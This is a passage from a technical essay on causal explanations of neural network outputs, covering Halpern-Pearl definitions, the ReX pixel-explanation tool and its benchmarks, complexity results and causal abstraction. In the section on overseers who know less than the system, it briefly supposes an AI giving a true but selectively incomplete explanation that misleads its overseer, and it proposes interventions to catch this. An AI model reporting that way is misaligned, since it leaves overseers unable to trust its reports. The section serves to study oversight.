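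For images, Chockler and Halpern mention a K that contains the original image and every partly covered version of it (what to cover it with is a further choice). This K specifies the alternatives that the explanation has to hold for, not the overseer's uncertainty, since an overseer looking at the original can see that none of it is covered. Somebody has to choose these alternatives even if the overseer knows the input perfectly.

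An overseer can also be unsure of the causal model. In that case, Halpern and Pearl let K contain pairs of a model and a context, and let an explanation include a statement about how the world works. Suppose the overseer doesn't know whether a network is A or B. K then has sixteen members, and x1 = 1 is an explanation relative to all of them. The facts x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 are not an explanation, because of one member, Network B on (1,1,1). They become an explanation if we add the statement that changing h1 never changes h2, which is true only of Network A.

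### Partial explanations

EX1 is strict, since one exception anywhere in K is enough to violate it. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a probability for each context and define a partial explanation with goodness (α, β):

- α is the probability that EX1(a) holds, among the contexts in K where X = x and φ are both true. It measures how often the cited facts include part of a cause.
- β is the probability that setting X to x makes φ true. It measures how reliably the cited facts secure the output.

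Strictly, α and β are thresholds that these probabilities must reach, and no strict subset of X may reach both. A full explanation has goodness (1, 1).

In Network B, if all eight inputs are equally likely, the explanation x2 = 1 with x3 = 1 has goodness (α, β) = (1/2, 1). Setting both to 1 always gives an output of 1, so β is 1. The two facts hold on (0,1,1), where each is part of a cause, and on (1,1,1), where neither is, so α is 1/2. If x1 were 1 with probability only 1/10, α would rise to 9/10 without any change to the network.

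The number α describes a population of inputs, so it can mislead an overseer judging a single input. An α of 9/10 may reassure the overseer even when the input is (1,1,1), where x2 and x3 contributed nothing.

Another of Gärdenfors's examples, about a suntan, has the structure of Network A. Victoria is tanned if she went to a tanning salon (x1), or if she went to the Canary Islands (x2) and it was sunny there (x3). People readily accept "she went to the Canaries" as the explanation, but it is only partial, since she might have had a rainy holiday and got her tan at the salon. Halpern and Pearl originally scored such explanations with a single number, which corresponds roughly to α. If the probability that it was sunny, given that she is tanned and went there, is 0.9, the trip has goodness 0.9. On the newer measure, x2 = 1 alone has goodness (2/3, 3/4) in Network A when the inputs are equally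 likely.

How reliably an input secures a label can differ greatly from how often it is part of the label's cause, even when the inputs do not affect one another. Chockler and Halpern construct a classifier in which one pixel secures the label with probability 0.9 but is almost never part of its cause (with 21 pixels, its α is 1 in 524,288). They call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows why their Theorem 1, which lets us skip the search for actual causes in a black-box model, has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations.

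Mothilal and colleagues require some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself, which is much stricter than Halpern's definition. Suppose all eight combinations of votes in the three-voter election are equally likely. "A voted for the candidate" then has goodness (1, 1) on Halpern's definition. On the stricter one, α falls to 1/4, because A's vote is a cause by itself only when B and C both abstain. With ten voters, α would be 1/512.

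Under the stricter condition, a full explanation must include even the people who didn't vote, so if only A votes, it must cite A's vote and the abstentions of B and C. An overseer who already knows that B and C abstained needs only A's vote under either definition, but Mothilal and colleagues always let K contain every possible input. Chockler and Halpern see the same problem in images. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws, but under the stricter condition an explanation must include all of these parts.

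People also want an explanation to have explanatory power, as well as goodness. For someone who thinks there is a slight chance of another combustible gas, the presence of oxygen is a very good partial explanation of a forest fire. But Halpern and Pearl say it has little explanatory power, because learning about the oxygen hardly raises the probability of a fire. They find that more powerful explanations tend to be more detailed and so less probable, and they know of no obvious way to settle the trade-off.

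### Explaining "no tumor"

The choice of probabilities matters in practice when a classifier reports that something is absent. Chockler and Halpern consider a program that labels brain scans "tumor" or "no tumor". The same definition applies to both labels. An explanation of "no tumor" needs pixels that keep the output at "no tumor" with high probability, and at least one of them must belong to a smallest change that would turn the output into "tumor".

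If the probabilities come from the general population, a single pixel can meet both requirements. One example is a healthy-looking pixel at a spot where some other patient has a tumor. Fixing it leaves the output at "no tumor" on nearly every scan, because nearly every scan gets that label anyway. Changing it and its neighbours to look like the other patient's tumor will usually produce the label "tumor". So α and β are both high, but a doctor would not accept that pixel as a reason to send the patient home.

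Chockler and Halpern respond by taking the probabilities from patients whose doctors already suspect a tumor and asking for values of α and β very close to 1. Suppose 70 per cent of these patients have no tumor. A single pixel then gives a β of only about 0.7, and an explanation that reaches 0.99 has to include pixels from all the likely tumor sites.

They also want to allow shorter explanations, like those of a radiologist who points a colleague to the most suspicious regions and says why they are harmless. They suggest lowering β, but if 70 per cent of the patients are clear, a single uninformative pixel again satisfies any β below about 0.7. They also suggest restricting K to scans that are blank outside the suspicious regions. This is safer because β can stay close to 1, but the explanation then gives no assurance that the blanked regions are free of tumors.

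The scan and the network are the same throughout, so all these differences come from K and the probabilities. A doctor who receives such an explanation needs to know which K and which probabilities were used.

### Explanation as communication

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, agree that explanations depend on the listener, but think that Halpern and Pearl put too much of this into the definition. Their single starting rule is that "φ because X = x" is true if X = x is an actual cause of φ, where each part of a cause counts as a cause. They intend the rest to follow from how helpful people talk to each other.

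A listener who takes such a statement literally discards every situation in which it would be false. The speaker anticipates this and chooses the statement that best helps the listener decide, after subtracting the effort of saying and understanding it. The listener can then also draw conclusions from what the speaker chose not to say. The goodness of an explanation is the listener's expected reward after hearing it minus their expected reward without it.

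The suntan example shows why this might be better than a fixed definition. "Because she went to the Canaries" does not count as an explanation under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 conditions, since the trip is not a cause in every situation where it took place. But the listener can work out that it must have been sunny. Similarly, if an overseer knows that a network is Network A and that its output was 1, and is truthfully told "because x2 = 1", they can infer that the input was (0,1,1) or (1,1,1), so x3 was also 1. If the network is Network B, they can infer from the same explanation that the input was (0,1,1).

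Harding and colleagues also object to the rule that an explanation must be something the listener doesn't already know. In one of their examples, Bob knows that a burned house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but he doesn't know which of these can cause a fire. He learns nothing new about that house from "Because the roof was thatched", but the explanation may persuade him to replace his own thatched roof.

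This objection is especially strong for neural networks, whose overseers can often see the entire input but don't know the causal graph. Suppose the overseer sees that the input is (1,1,1) and wants to know whether the network is A or B. The overseer can already see that x2 = 1, but can still learn from a truthful "because x2 = 1" that the network is A, since x2 is part of a cause only in Network A.

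"Because x1 = 1" is true of both networks, so taken literally it doesn't distinguish them. But a helpful speaker would have mentioned x2 when explaining Network A, so an overseer who assumes the speaker is helpful can infer that the explanation is about the other network. Harding and colleagues give a similar example. Bob is late and has also forgotten Charlie's birthday, and he asks Alice why Charlie is cross. If she answers "because you were late", he learns that the forgotten birthday isn't a reason.

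Finally, they object to the requirement that explanations be minimal. If two flatmates have both been drinking Bob's milk, either name would explain why the carton is half empty, but Bob needs both names to make it stop. Similarly, an engineer who wants to turn off Network A's output on (1,1,1) needs to know about both routes.

When the speaker doesn't know what the listener plans to do, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome, and they score each variable by how often changing it would change the outcome. These scores reproduce the finding from psychology experiments that people tend to cite the more unusual of two causes when the outcome needs both, and the more usual one when either is enough.

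When all inputs are equally likely, the scores of x1, x2 and x3 are their average effects, which are the same in both networks. The hidden units also have the same scores in both, 3/4 for h1 and 1/2 for h2. An overseer who only wants to control such outputs by setting one variable therefore gains nothing from learning whether the network is A or B, though the difference matters to someone who wants to know what produced this particular output.

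This is a strong case for taking the listener into account, but it is about conversation between people. Harding and colleagues chose the pay-offs in their examples, and none of the examples involves a neural network. They also assume that the speaker knows the true causal structure and wants to help. Working out that structure is most of the work of explaining a large network.

### Faithfulness to the network

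Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that has learned a general way to do its task already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the steps by which it gets from input to output. In their view, the researcher's job is to extract that explanation.

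An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer match the network's own. An explanation that matches only the network's outputs is behaviourally faithful. Neither definition refers to the person who receives the explanation.

If we use Network A's equations to explain Network B, they correctly predict all eight outputs and 15 of the 16 hidden values, missing only h2 on (1,1,1). If the distribution leaves out that input, the explanation is perfectly faithful by this measure, even though it lacks the arrow from h1 to h2. The measure therefore depends on which inputs someone chose to compare, much as Halpern's definition depends on K, although it doesn't depend on who is asking. To reveal the missing arrow without using that input, we would have to intervene on the hidden units.

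Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the *best* explanation depends on the interpreter. People start with different concepts and find different things easy to understand. They also want explanations for different purposes. Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. They would conflict if a listener's interests could make a false causal claim true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen came close to saying this when he argued that there may be no special explanatory relation, only information that people want. Harding and colleagues explicitly decline to go that far. They discuss a fatal road accident that a doctor attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to careless driving, and a carriage-builder to a faulty brake. On their reading, each person cites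 a different part of one large causal model, and all of these parts belong to the model regardless of who asks.

The graph and the input determine the causes, and the overseer's situation determines which of them are worth citing and how many facts are enough. Networks A and B support this. On (1,1,1), which of Network A's inputs to mention depends on what the overseer knows and wants to do, but in Network B, "because x2 = 1" is false for every overseer.

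Researchers still disagree about where the causal graph comes from. The causes depend on which variables someone chooses, and people choose variables they expect to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Anyone who uses one has already assumed that the network's features combine linearly and that only a few are active at a time. If that assumption is wrong, the resulting graph may reflect the researcher's expectations more than the network's computation.

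### When the overseer knows less than the system

In the cases so far, somebody else could supply the information the overseer lacked. It is harder for an overseer to judge the output of a system that may know relevant things the overseer doesn't, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the informed oversight problem in 2016. The overseer's K may then be wrong, and the overseer may have no way of noticing.

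Making K too large does little harm. If a set of facts satisfies EX1 relative to K, it also satisfies EX1 relative to any subset of K. A needlessly uncertain overseer will get an explanation that is longer than necessary but still correct.

Leaving the actual input out of K is much worse. Suppose an overseer of Network A wrongly believes that x3 is 1, when the input is (1,1,0). Relative to this K, x2 = 1 is an explanation of the output, and x2 is in fact 1. But h2 is off, and the output is due entirely to x1. Halpern and Pearl point out that we can require K to contain the actual context, which turns the overseer's beliefs into knowledge. An outside observer can apply this requirement, but the overseer can't tell from K whether it is met.

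K can also leave out something that only the system detects. Suppose x1 is a pattern in the input that the overseer has never noticed, so every context in K has x1 = 0. On (1,1,1), this overseer will explain the output by x2 and x3 and expect the output to disappear if either is switched off. That explanation misses one of the two routes in Network A and is entirely wrong in Network B.

An experiment can expose the mistake in both networks. The overseer switches x2 off, keeps the rest of the real input unchanged and reruns the network. The output stays at 1, which is impossible in every context in K, so the overseer learns that something is missing, but not what. This works because we can rerun a network on its actual input without understanding everything in that input.

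Sometimes the overseer has no word for what is missing. Halpern notes that a statement cannot be an explanation if the chosen variables cannot express it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a companion paper by Ayonrinde that proposes teaching people the machine's concepts, which would give overseers more variables. But a new name does not always add understanding. Halpern and Pearl observe that turning an unexplained outside factor into a named variable can create an explanation where there was none, and they compare this to inventing gods to account for puzzling events. A label for a group of neurons should therefore come with evidence of what changes when someone intervenes on those neurons.

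The overseer might also ask the system itself for the explanation. The system may not be the helpful speaker that Harding and colleagues assume, so it is risky to draw conclusions from what it leaves out. If a system built like Network A reports "because x1 = 1" on (1,1,1), the report is true, but an overseer who trusted the system to be helpful would wrongly conclude that x2 and x3 played no part. Switching x1 off would show that the output has another source, regardless of what the system had said.

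## How are minimal sufficient causes computed, and how reliable are they?

Theorem 1 of Chockler and Halpern reduces finding the sufficient causes of a black-box model's output to finding the minimal sufficient sets of inputs. We can check all eight subsets of three inputs by hand, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. Programs that explain image classifiers can search only a tiny part of these, so an overseer who relies on the answer needs to know what the search may have missed.

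### Why exact computation is hard

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. For example, one setting of the variables that makes a logical formula true is enough to prove that the formula can be true. The class co-NP is defined the same way for "no" answers. Every known method for the hardest problems in either class can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The polynomial hierarchy extends these classes to questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every", with one more alternation at each level.

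*Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2003) places Halpern and Pearl's original definition of an explanation in this hierarchy. Recognising an explanation is roughly a second-level problem, and deciding whether a given set of variables contains one is roughly a third-level problem. Each drops by about one level if every variable has only two values. These results assume that K is given as an explicit list of contexts. Recognising an explanation becomes considerably harder if a rule specifies K instead, as it must when K contains every possible image.

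Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause is easier to check. The checking problem is complete for the class DP, which combines one NP question with one co-NP question. Here the NP question is whether some change satisfies AC2, and the co-NP question is whether AC3 holds, meaning that no proper subset of the candidate cause also satisfies AC2.

The problem is easier still for black-box models. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that restores the original label when every other pixel is masked. A single run of the network shows whether a set restores the label, but checking that the set is minimal is co-NP-complete. The proof turns any logical formula into a classifier that outputs 1 when either the formula is true or all the pixels are visible, but not both. The full set of pixels is then minimal exactly when nothing satisfies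 the formula. A fast test for minimality would therefore give a fast test for unsatisfiable formulas, and no such test is known.

Some networks are simple enough for exact answers. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* gives a quick way to compute degrees of responsibility for formulas that mention each variable once, such as Network A's x1 OR (x2 AND x3). On (1,1,1), a first pass works upwards through the formula and finds the fewest inputs that must change to flip each part: one for x2 AND x3, one for x1 and two for the whole formula. A second pass works downwards to compute each input's responsibility. An input on one side of the OR can change the output only once the other side is 0, which takes one change, so each input gets the responsibility of 1/2 found earlier. Network B's formula mentions x1 twice, so the method does not apply until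 the formula is simplified. For formulas in general, the paper uses exhaustive search.

### How ReX finds a small set of pixels

ReX is an open-source program that approximates these explanations for images. It needs the picture and the ability to run the classifier, but no access to the weights. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. **Split.** ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles.
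2. **Mask.** It masks every combination of rectangles by setting their pixels to 0, and runs the network on each result. Fifteen combinations leave something visible, and one of those is the original image.
3. **Score.** A rectangle scores 1/m if the smallest explanation that includes it, counted in rectangles, has m members. It scores 0 if no explanation includes it.
4. **Refine.** ReX takes the smallest combination that kept the label and cuts its rectangles into four again. If the combination has two rectangles, ReX leaves one fully visible while it refines the other, and then swaps them. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score.
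5. **Average.** It repeats all this from 20 random starting cuts and shares each rectangle's score equally among its pixels.
6. **Build.** Starting from a fully masked image, ReX uncovers the pixels in order of their scores until the original label returns.

The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of pixels. The repetition in step 5 matters because a single random cut gives a crude map. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one round shows roughly where the bus is. After 100 rounds, the highest scores cluster around the rear tyre.

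We can follow the scoring on Network A by treating its three inputs as the rectangles. On (1,1,1), x1 keeps the output at 1 by itself and scores 1, while x2 and x3 need each other and score 1/2. ReX uncovers x1 first and returns {x1}. The paper's pseudocode, however, uses Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, under which all three inputs tie at 1/2. If the tie happens to put x2 first and x1 second, ReX returns {x1, x2}, which is sufficient but not minimal. (The paper's own worked example follows the 1/m score.)

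The final set restores the label regardless of the scores, because step 6 tests it on the network. The paper also proves that the procedure always ends. But the set may not be minimal, because step 6 only adds pixels and never tries to remove one. Removing pixels one at a time afterwards would help but wouldn't guarantee a minimal set, because a network may keep its label when two pixels are removed together even if it loses the label when either is removed alone.

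The ranking also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. The method's developers acknowledge that this can fail, especially with images designed to fool the network, but say they have not seen it fail in practice. They describe the sets as very close to minimal on real images and point to their small size. The sets are smaller than those of other tools, but that doesn't show how small the smallest possible set would be.

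### Testing ReX against other tools

The developers compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers (ResNet50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Large). The other tools include Grad-CAM, which traces the decision back to a late layer of the network, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the image. RISE averages over random maskings, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. These tools only rank pixels or regions, so the developers used ReX's last step to turn each ranking into a sufficient set. The table gives the average size of these sets on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as a percentage of the image.

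| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

The developers also used the photograph collections VOC2012 and ECSSD, and ImageNet pictures with patches pasted over them. ReX produced the smallest sets in all twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. According to the paper's summary, ReX's explanations take up 3 to 5 per cent of the image. This is right for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but explanations for the ViT averaged between 14 and 22 per cent.

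The results on the other measures are less one-sided. An insertion curve shows how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels are added in ranked order. ReX had the best curve in seven of the twelve pairings, but LIME beat it on all four datasets with the ViT. On VOC2012 with ResNet50, 64 per cent of ReX's set lay inside the outline people had drawn around the object, compared with 32 per cent for the next best tool. With the same network on ECSSD, Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX. In the test with pasted patches, which a good explanation should avoid, 97 per cent of ReX's set lay outside the patch on ResNet50, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other tools. ReX took about 6 seconds per image and Grad-CAM about 4, including the last step.

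ReX should do best on size, since it is the only one of these tools designed to find small sufficient sets. Checking whether its ranking is right requires cases with known answers. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* supplies some by computing exact responsibilities for randomly generated formulas and comparing them with each tool's output. A version of ReX for such data, B-ReX, came closest to the exact values. On formulas where turning a variable on can turn the output off, it identified the right top variables in 34 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 15 to 40 per cent for Shapley values. B-ReX was still often wrong, even though these problems are far smaller than an image. Two of ReX's developers, Hana Chockler and David Kelly, also worked on this comparison, and one or both took part in most of the other experiments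 with ReX described below.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

A sufficient set of pixels can restore a label with very low confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. Given only the sufficient set, the network still ranks "washbasin" first among a thousand labels, but with a confidence of 0.04. An overseer would hardly take those pixels as the reason for the original decision.

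They therefore add further definitions. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels that changes the original image's label when masked. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. An explanation is δ-confident if it keeps the network's confidence at or above a chosen fraction δ of the original. They add "adjustment pixels" to a complete explanation to match the original confidence exactly.

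On the input (1,1,1), when masked inputs are set to 0, the sufficient explanations for both of our networks are {x1} and {x2, x3}. The necessary explanations are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which are also the complete ones. An overseer can learn from the complete explanation {x1, x2} that masking both inputs turns the output off, but cannot learn how to turn it off from {x1} alone.

Kelly and Chockler compute complete explanations by taking pixels in ReX's order, adding each to a blank image and removing it from the original. They stop when the added pixels get the right label with enough confidence and the remaining pixels no longer do. In the washbasin example, the complete explanation has a confidence of about 0.76, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph, and the rest of the image gets the label "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence requires 82 per cent of the image.

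Across three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4 per cent of the image, but sets that reproduced the original confidence averaged about 53 per cent. Starting from LIME's ranking, the averages were 14 and 54 per cent. A small explanation therefore accounts for the label but leaves out much of what produced the network's original confidence.

In the most troubling example, ReX found a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" on a blank background. Adding as few as 20 more pixels from the same photograph (10, according to the caption) changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the network labels the whole photograph "ladybug". A sufficient cause must guarantee the output in every context, but a ReX explanation guarantees it only when the rest of the image is blank. That guarantee may not hold even when the added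 pixels come from the same photograph.

A network is monotone if uncovering more of the input never loses the label. Networks A and B are monotone because turning an input on never turns the output off. Kelly and Chockler define a stronger explanation that must hold under every partial masking of the image. Their program is meant to approximate this explanation, but it tests only two images at each step, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for the others.

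### What minimal sets show about different architectures

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) also used these sets to compare networks. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, they ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 15 classifiers, three from each of five architectures. The table gives the range of average set sizes within each architecture and the accuracy on the 500 pictures with known labels.

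| Architecture | Size of set (% of image) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1 | 88.0–89.4 |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0 | 89.0–89.4 |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6 | 87.2–90.0 |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4 | 82.8–84.2 |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0 | 80.0–84.0 |

The sets also differed in location. Even on pictures that the models labelled correctly, the average overlap between the best models of two architectures ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. One model identified a seashell from a region that none of the models shown alongside it used. An explanation of one classifier's output is therefore poor evidence about another classifier, even when both give the same answer.

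Misclassified images had larger sets, by an average of 2.6 per cent of the image after adjusting for differences between models. Kelly and colleagues suggest that an unusually large set could be a warning that a label is wrong, though they acknowledge that such a small difference may have little practical use.

They also suggest that the tiny sets of the largest models may indicate overfitting, which would be worrying in medicine or driving. But a small set also means that the network still recognises an object when nearly everything around it is blank, which they count as a strength. The size of the set depends on both how much of the object the network needs and how well it copes with masking, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

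### Proving that the other inputs cannot matter

Logic-based methods require a stronger guarantee. An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a minimal set of inputs whose actual values ensure the output whatever values the other inputs take. Kelly and Chockler prove that this is the same as an explanation of a black-box model relative to K when K contains every possible input.

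Finding a minimal sufficient cause requires a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output for a whole region of inputs. Many verifiers take the lowest and highest value of each input and compute bounds on the output. If those bounds are too loose to settle whether the statement is true, the verifier splits the region and tries each part separately, which is called branch and bound.

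We start with every input fixed at its actual value and free them one at a time. After each step, the verifier has to prove that the freed inputs cannot change the output. If it succeeds, the input stays free, and if it finds a counterexample, we fix the input again. For Network A on (1,1,1), the order matters:

- **Freeing x1 first.** With x2 and x3 fixed at 1, the output is 1 whatever x1 is, so x1 stays free. Freeing x2 or x3 as well would allow an output of 0, so we keep both. The explanation is {x2, x3}.
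- **Freeing x3 first.** With x1 fixed at 1, the output is 1 whatever the others are, so x3 stays free, and then x2 does too. Freeing x1 as well would allow an output of 0. The explanation is {x1}.

One pass through the inputs is enough to find a minimal sufficient cause, even if the network is not monotone. If fixing some inputs guarantees the output whatever values the others take, fixing more inputs cannot break the guarantee. So if we could not free an input early in the pass, we cannot free it later, when fewer others are fixed. ReX's test on a blank background lacks this property, as the ladybug example shows.

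The verifier's proofs are the computationally hard part. Kelly and Chockler state that recognising an abductive explanation is co-NP-complete, like recognising a ReX explanation. Their argument relies on checking the contexts in K one by one, which is quick only if K is a short list. When K contains every input, we need a proof that the set is sufficient and, for each member, a counterexample showing that the set is no longer sufficient without it. The first is a co-NP question and the second is an NP question, and the complexity class DP contains problems that combine the two.

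For a monotone network, a single run can prove that a set of inputs is sufficient. We set all the freed inputs to 0, and if the output is still 1, no other values can turn it off. ReX uses this test, so surviving the mask is a proof on Networks A and B, but on an image classifier it only shows that the output holds for one setting of the freed inputs.

Kelly and Chockler argue that logic-based methods are practical only for monotone or linear models and are therefore unsuitable for image classifiers. Their paper does not test this claim, and they develop a competing tool. The definition does not require such a model, but the computation needed for a proof can grow exponentially for a general network, so their doubts about scale are reasonable.

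Researchers also disagree about whether explanations for images should carry the stronger guarantee, which holds whatever values the other pixels take. In a picture of a ladybug, those pixels could form a large bus, and an explanation that guarantees the label "ladybug" even then might have to include most of the picture. On similar grounds, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* rejects the requirement as giving much less intuitive results. An overseer who wants to know which part of the picture the network recognised may agree, but someone who has to certify that nothing else in the input could change a decision needs the stronger guarantee.

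### How sufficient sets and minimal changes determine each other

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that can be changed to alter the output while the others stay fixed. In a black-box model, these sets are the actual causes, so the actual causes on (1,1,1) are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. These sets are closely related to the abductive explanations {x1} and {x2, x3}.

Changing the inputs in a set Y can change the output exactly when the inputs outside Y are not sufficient for it. This means that no minimal sufficient set lies entirely outside Y, so Y shares at least one input with each of them. The minimal changes are therefore the minimal sets that "hit" every minimal sufficient set. If the minimal sufficient sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}, the actual causes are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both actual causes are {x1} and {x2, x3}.

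This relation is called hitting-set duality. Anyone with a complete list of one kind of set can compute all the sets of the other kind without running the network again.

Kelly and Chockler prove that a set of pixels that stays sufficient under every partial masking of the other pixels shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If the network is not monotone, this duality can fail for a set that is sufficient only on a blank background. An engineer therefore can't rely on ReX's sufficient sets to work out which pixels would change the label.

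### The masking value

ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after the network's usual preprocessing, so they may not look black. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that almost every image ReX tests is unlike anything in the training data. They are somewhat reassured that the networks still label these images sensibly and that the resulting pixel sets nearly always overlap the object. This is evidence that the results aren't complete nonsense, but it doesn't show that a different masking value would produce the same set.

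Sometimes the masking value alone determines the explanation. If the network gives the fully masked image the same label as the original, the explanation is the empty set. This would happen in Network A if we masked inputs with 1 instead of 0. It may well happen with tumor scans too, if the network labels a blank scan "no tumor" as it does a healthy one.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, agree that masking is less informative when a label means that something is absent. For a healthy-looking scan, they look for a small change that would turn the label into "tumor". Their program finds a similar scan that the classifier labels "tumor", in which ReX has already identified the pixels responsible for that label. It then changes the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy-looking scan step by step towards the values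 of those pixels. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

They tested this method on 560 brain images and 277 skin images, all labelled negative by the classifiers. They report that it changed the classifiers' predictions with smaller alterations than methods that use a second network to generate images. The altered image need not look like a real tumor, since their aim is to find what the classifier reacts to, including alterations that it mistakes for disease but no doctor would.

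For ordinary labels, one precaution is to repeat the analysis with several masking values. Kelly and Chockler allow any masking function, including one that places the candidate pixels on top of another photograph, and define explanations that must work for every masking function in a set. An explanation that works on several backgrounds deserves more trust than one that works only when the other pixels are set to zero, though it is still not a proof.

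### Several explanations, and only one on display

ReX shows the explanation with the highest responsibility, but there may be others. In the bus picture, the region around the rear tyre is enough for the label, and so is a separate region around the front tyre together with a sliver of the rear one. A photograph of a starfish has four separate explanations. ReX can also miss explanations because, to save time, it refines only the smallest combination of rectangles that keeps the label by default.

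An overseer who sees only {x1} for Network A may wrongly expect the output to disappear without x1. A later extension of ReX finds several explanations from the same map of scores, but there are often too many to list them all. For example, a network that outputs 1 when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets when all 20 are on.

Multiple explanations also make deletion curves harder to interpret. A deletion curve records how quickly confidence falls as pixels are removed in ranked order, and researchers usually treat a fast fall as a sign of a good ranking. ReX does poorly on this measure. With ResNet50 on ImageNet it scored 0.34, against 0.10 for the best tool, where a lower score means a faster fall. The developers argue that an image with four explanations keeps its label until all four are damaged, so a slow fall may reflect the image and not a mistake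 in the ranking. The starfish example supports their argument, but the argument also excuses a poor result for their own tool. It would be more convincing if they had compared the tools on images known to have only one explanation.

For Network B, a longer list could be misleading because on input (1,1,1) it would include {x2, x3}, which had no part in causing the output.

### Inputs that depend on one another

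Everything so far assumes that we can change one input without changing the others. This assumption fails when we need to explain what effect a rise in a loan applicant's salary would have. The ReX developers accept that it may also fail for concept bottleneck models, which first translate an image into human concepts, such as "has a beak", and then base their decision on those concepts.

Suppose x2 always copies x1 in the world that supplies Network A's inputs. On (1,1,1), setting x1 to 0 then also sets x2 to 0, and the output becomes 0. So x1 is an actual cause by itself, and AC3 rules out the pairs {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. x2 and x3 are no longer part of any cause, even though the network has not changed.

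*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a method for such cases. The user supplies a causal model of the inputs, in which every variable is 0 or 1, and a threshold that separates the two possible decisions. The program checks candidate causes from smallest to largest, up to a chosen maximum size. It skips any candidate that contains a cause it has already found, so the causes it returns satisfy AC3.

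For each candidate, the program decides whether AC2 holds for some choice of variables to keep at their actual values. Checking these choices separately would take too long, so the program treats all the inputs they could produce as one region and passes that region to a verifier. If the output cannot cross the threshold anywhere in the region, the program discards the candidate. If the output crosses the threshold everywhere in the region, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the program computes tighter bounds and then splits the region.

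In our example, the candidate x1 gives a region in which x1 is 0, x3 is 1, and x2 is 0 if it follows x1 or 1 if we hold it at its actual value. The output could be 0 or 1, so the program splits the region on x2. When x2 is 0, the output is 0, which confirms that x1 is a cause.

Strobel and colleagues claim that their method finds every minimal cause up to the chosen size, whereas a recent gradient-based search by Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi gives only approximate answers. They tested their method on a model of a security protocol called Steal Master Key, combined with a network that predicts a risk score. They report that it beat three alternatives in most cases as they varied the size of the network, the number of users and the maximum size of a cause. Brute force and integer programming soon became too slow, and a heuristic search often returned incomplete causes. They describe these results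 as preliminary, give no figures, and leave larger networks and real data to future work.

The guarantee is also only as reliable as the causal model of the inputs, which somebody has to supply. The number of candidate sets grows quickly with the number of inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, not counting larger sets. For now the method suits networks with a modest number of inputs whose causal relations people already understand, such as a network that computes a risk score based on a known protocol.

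## When does a simpler causal model describe what a network computes?

An overseer cannot distinguish Networks A and B by testing their inputs and outputs, and so needs a causal model of what happens in between. Causal abstraction is a way to check whether such a model correctly describes the network.

Predicting the outputs is not enough. Consider a simpler model with two intermediate variables, P and Q:

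- P = x1
- Q = x2 AND x3
- y = P OR Q

This model predicts the output of both networks on all eight inputs. If P stands for h1 and Q for h2, it also correctly describes the inside of Network A. It is wrong about the inside of Network B, where h2 depends on h1 as well as on x2 and x3.

### Two routes that must agree

To compare a detailed model with a simpler one, we need two maps. The map τ takes each state of the detailed model, meaning a value for every variable, to a state of the simpler model. The map ω takes interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the simpler one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the basic requirement as two routes that end at the same place:

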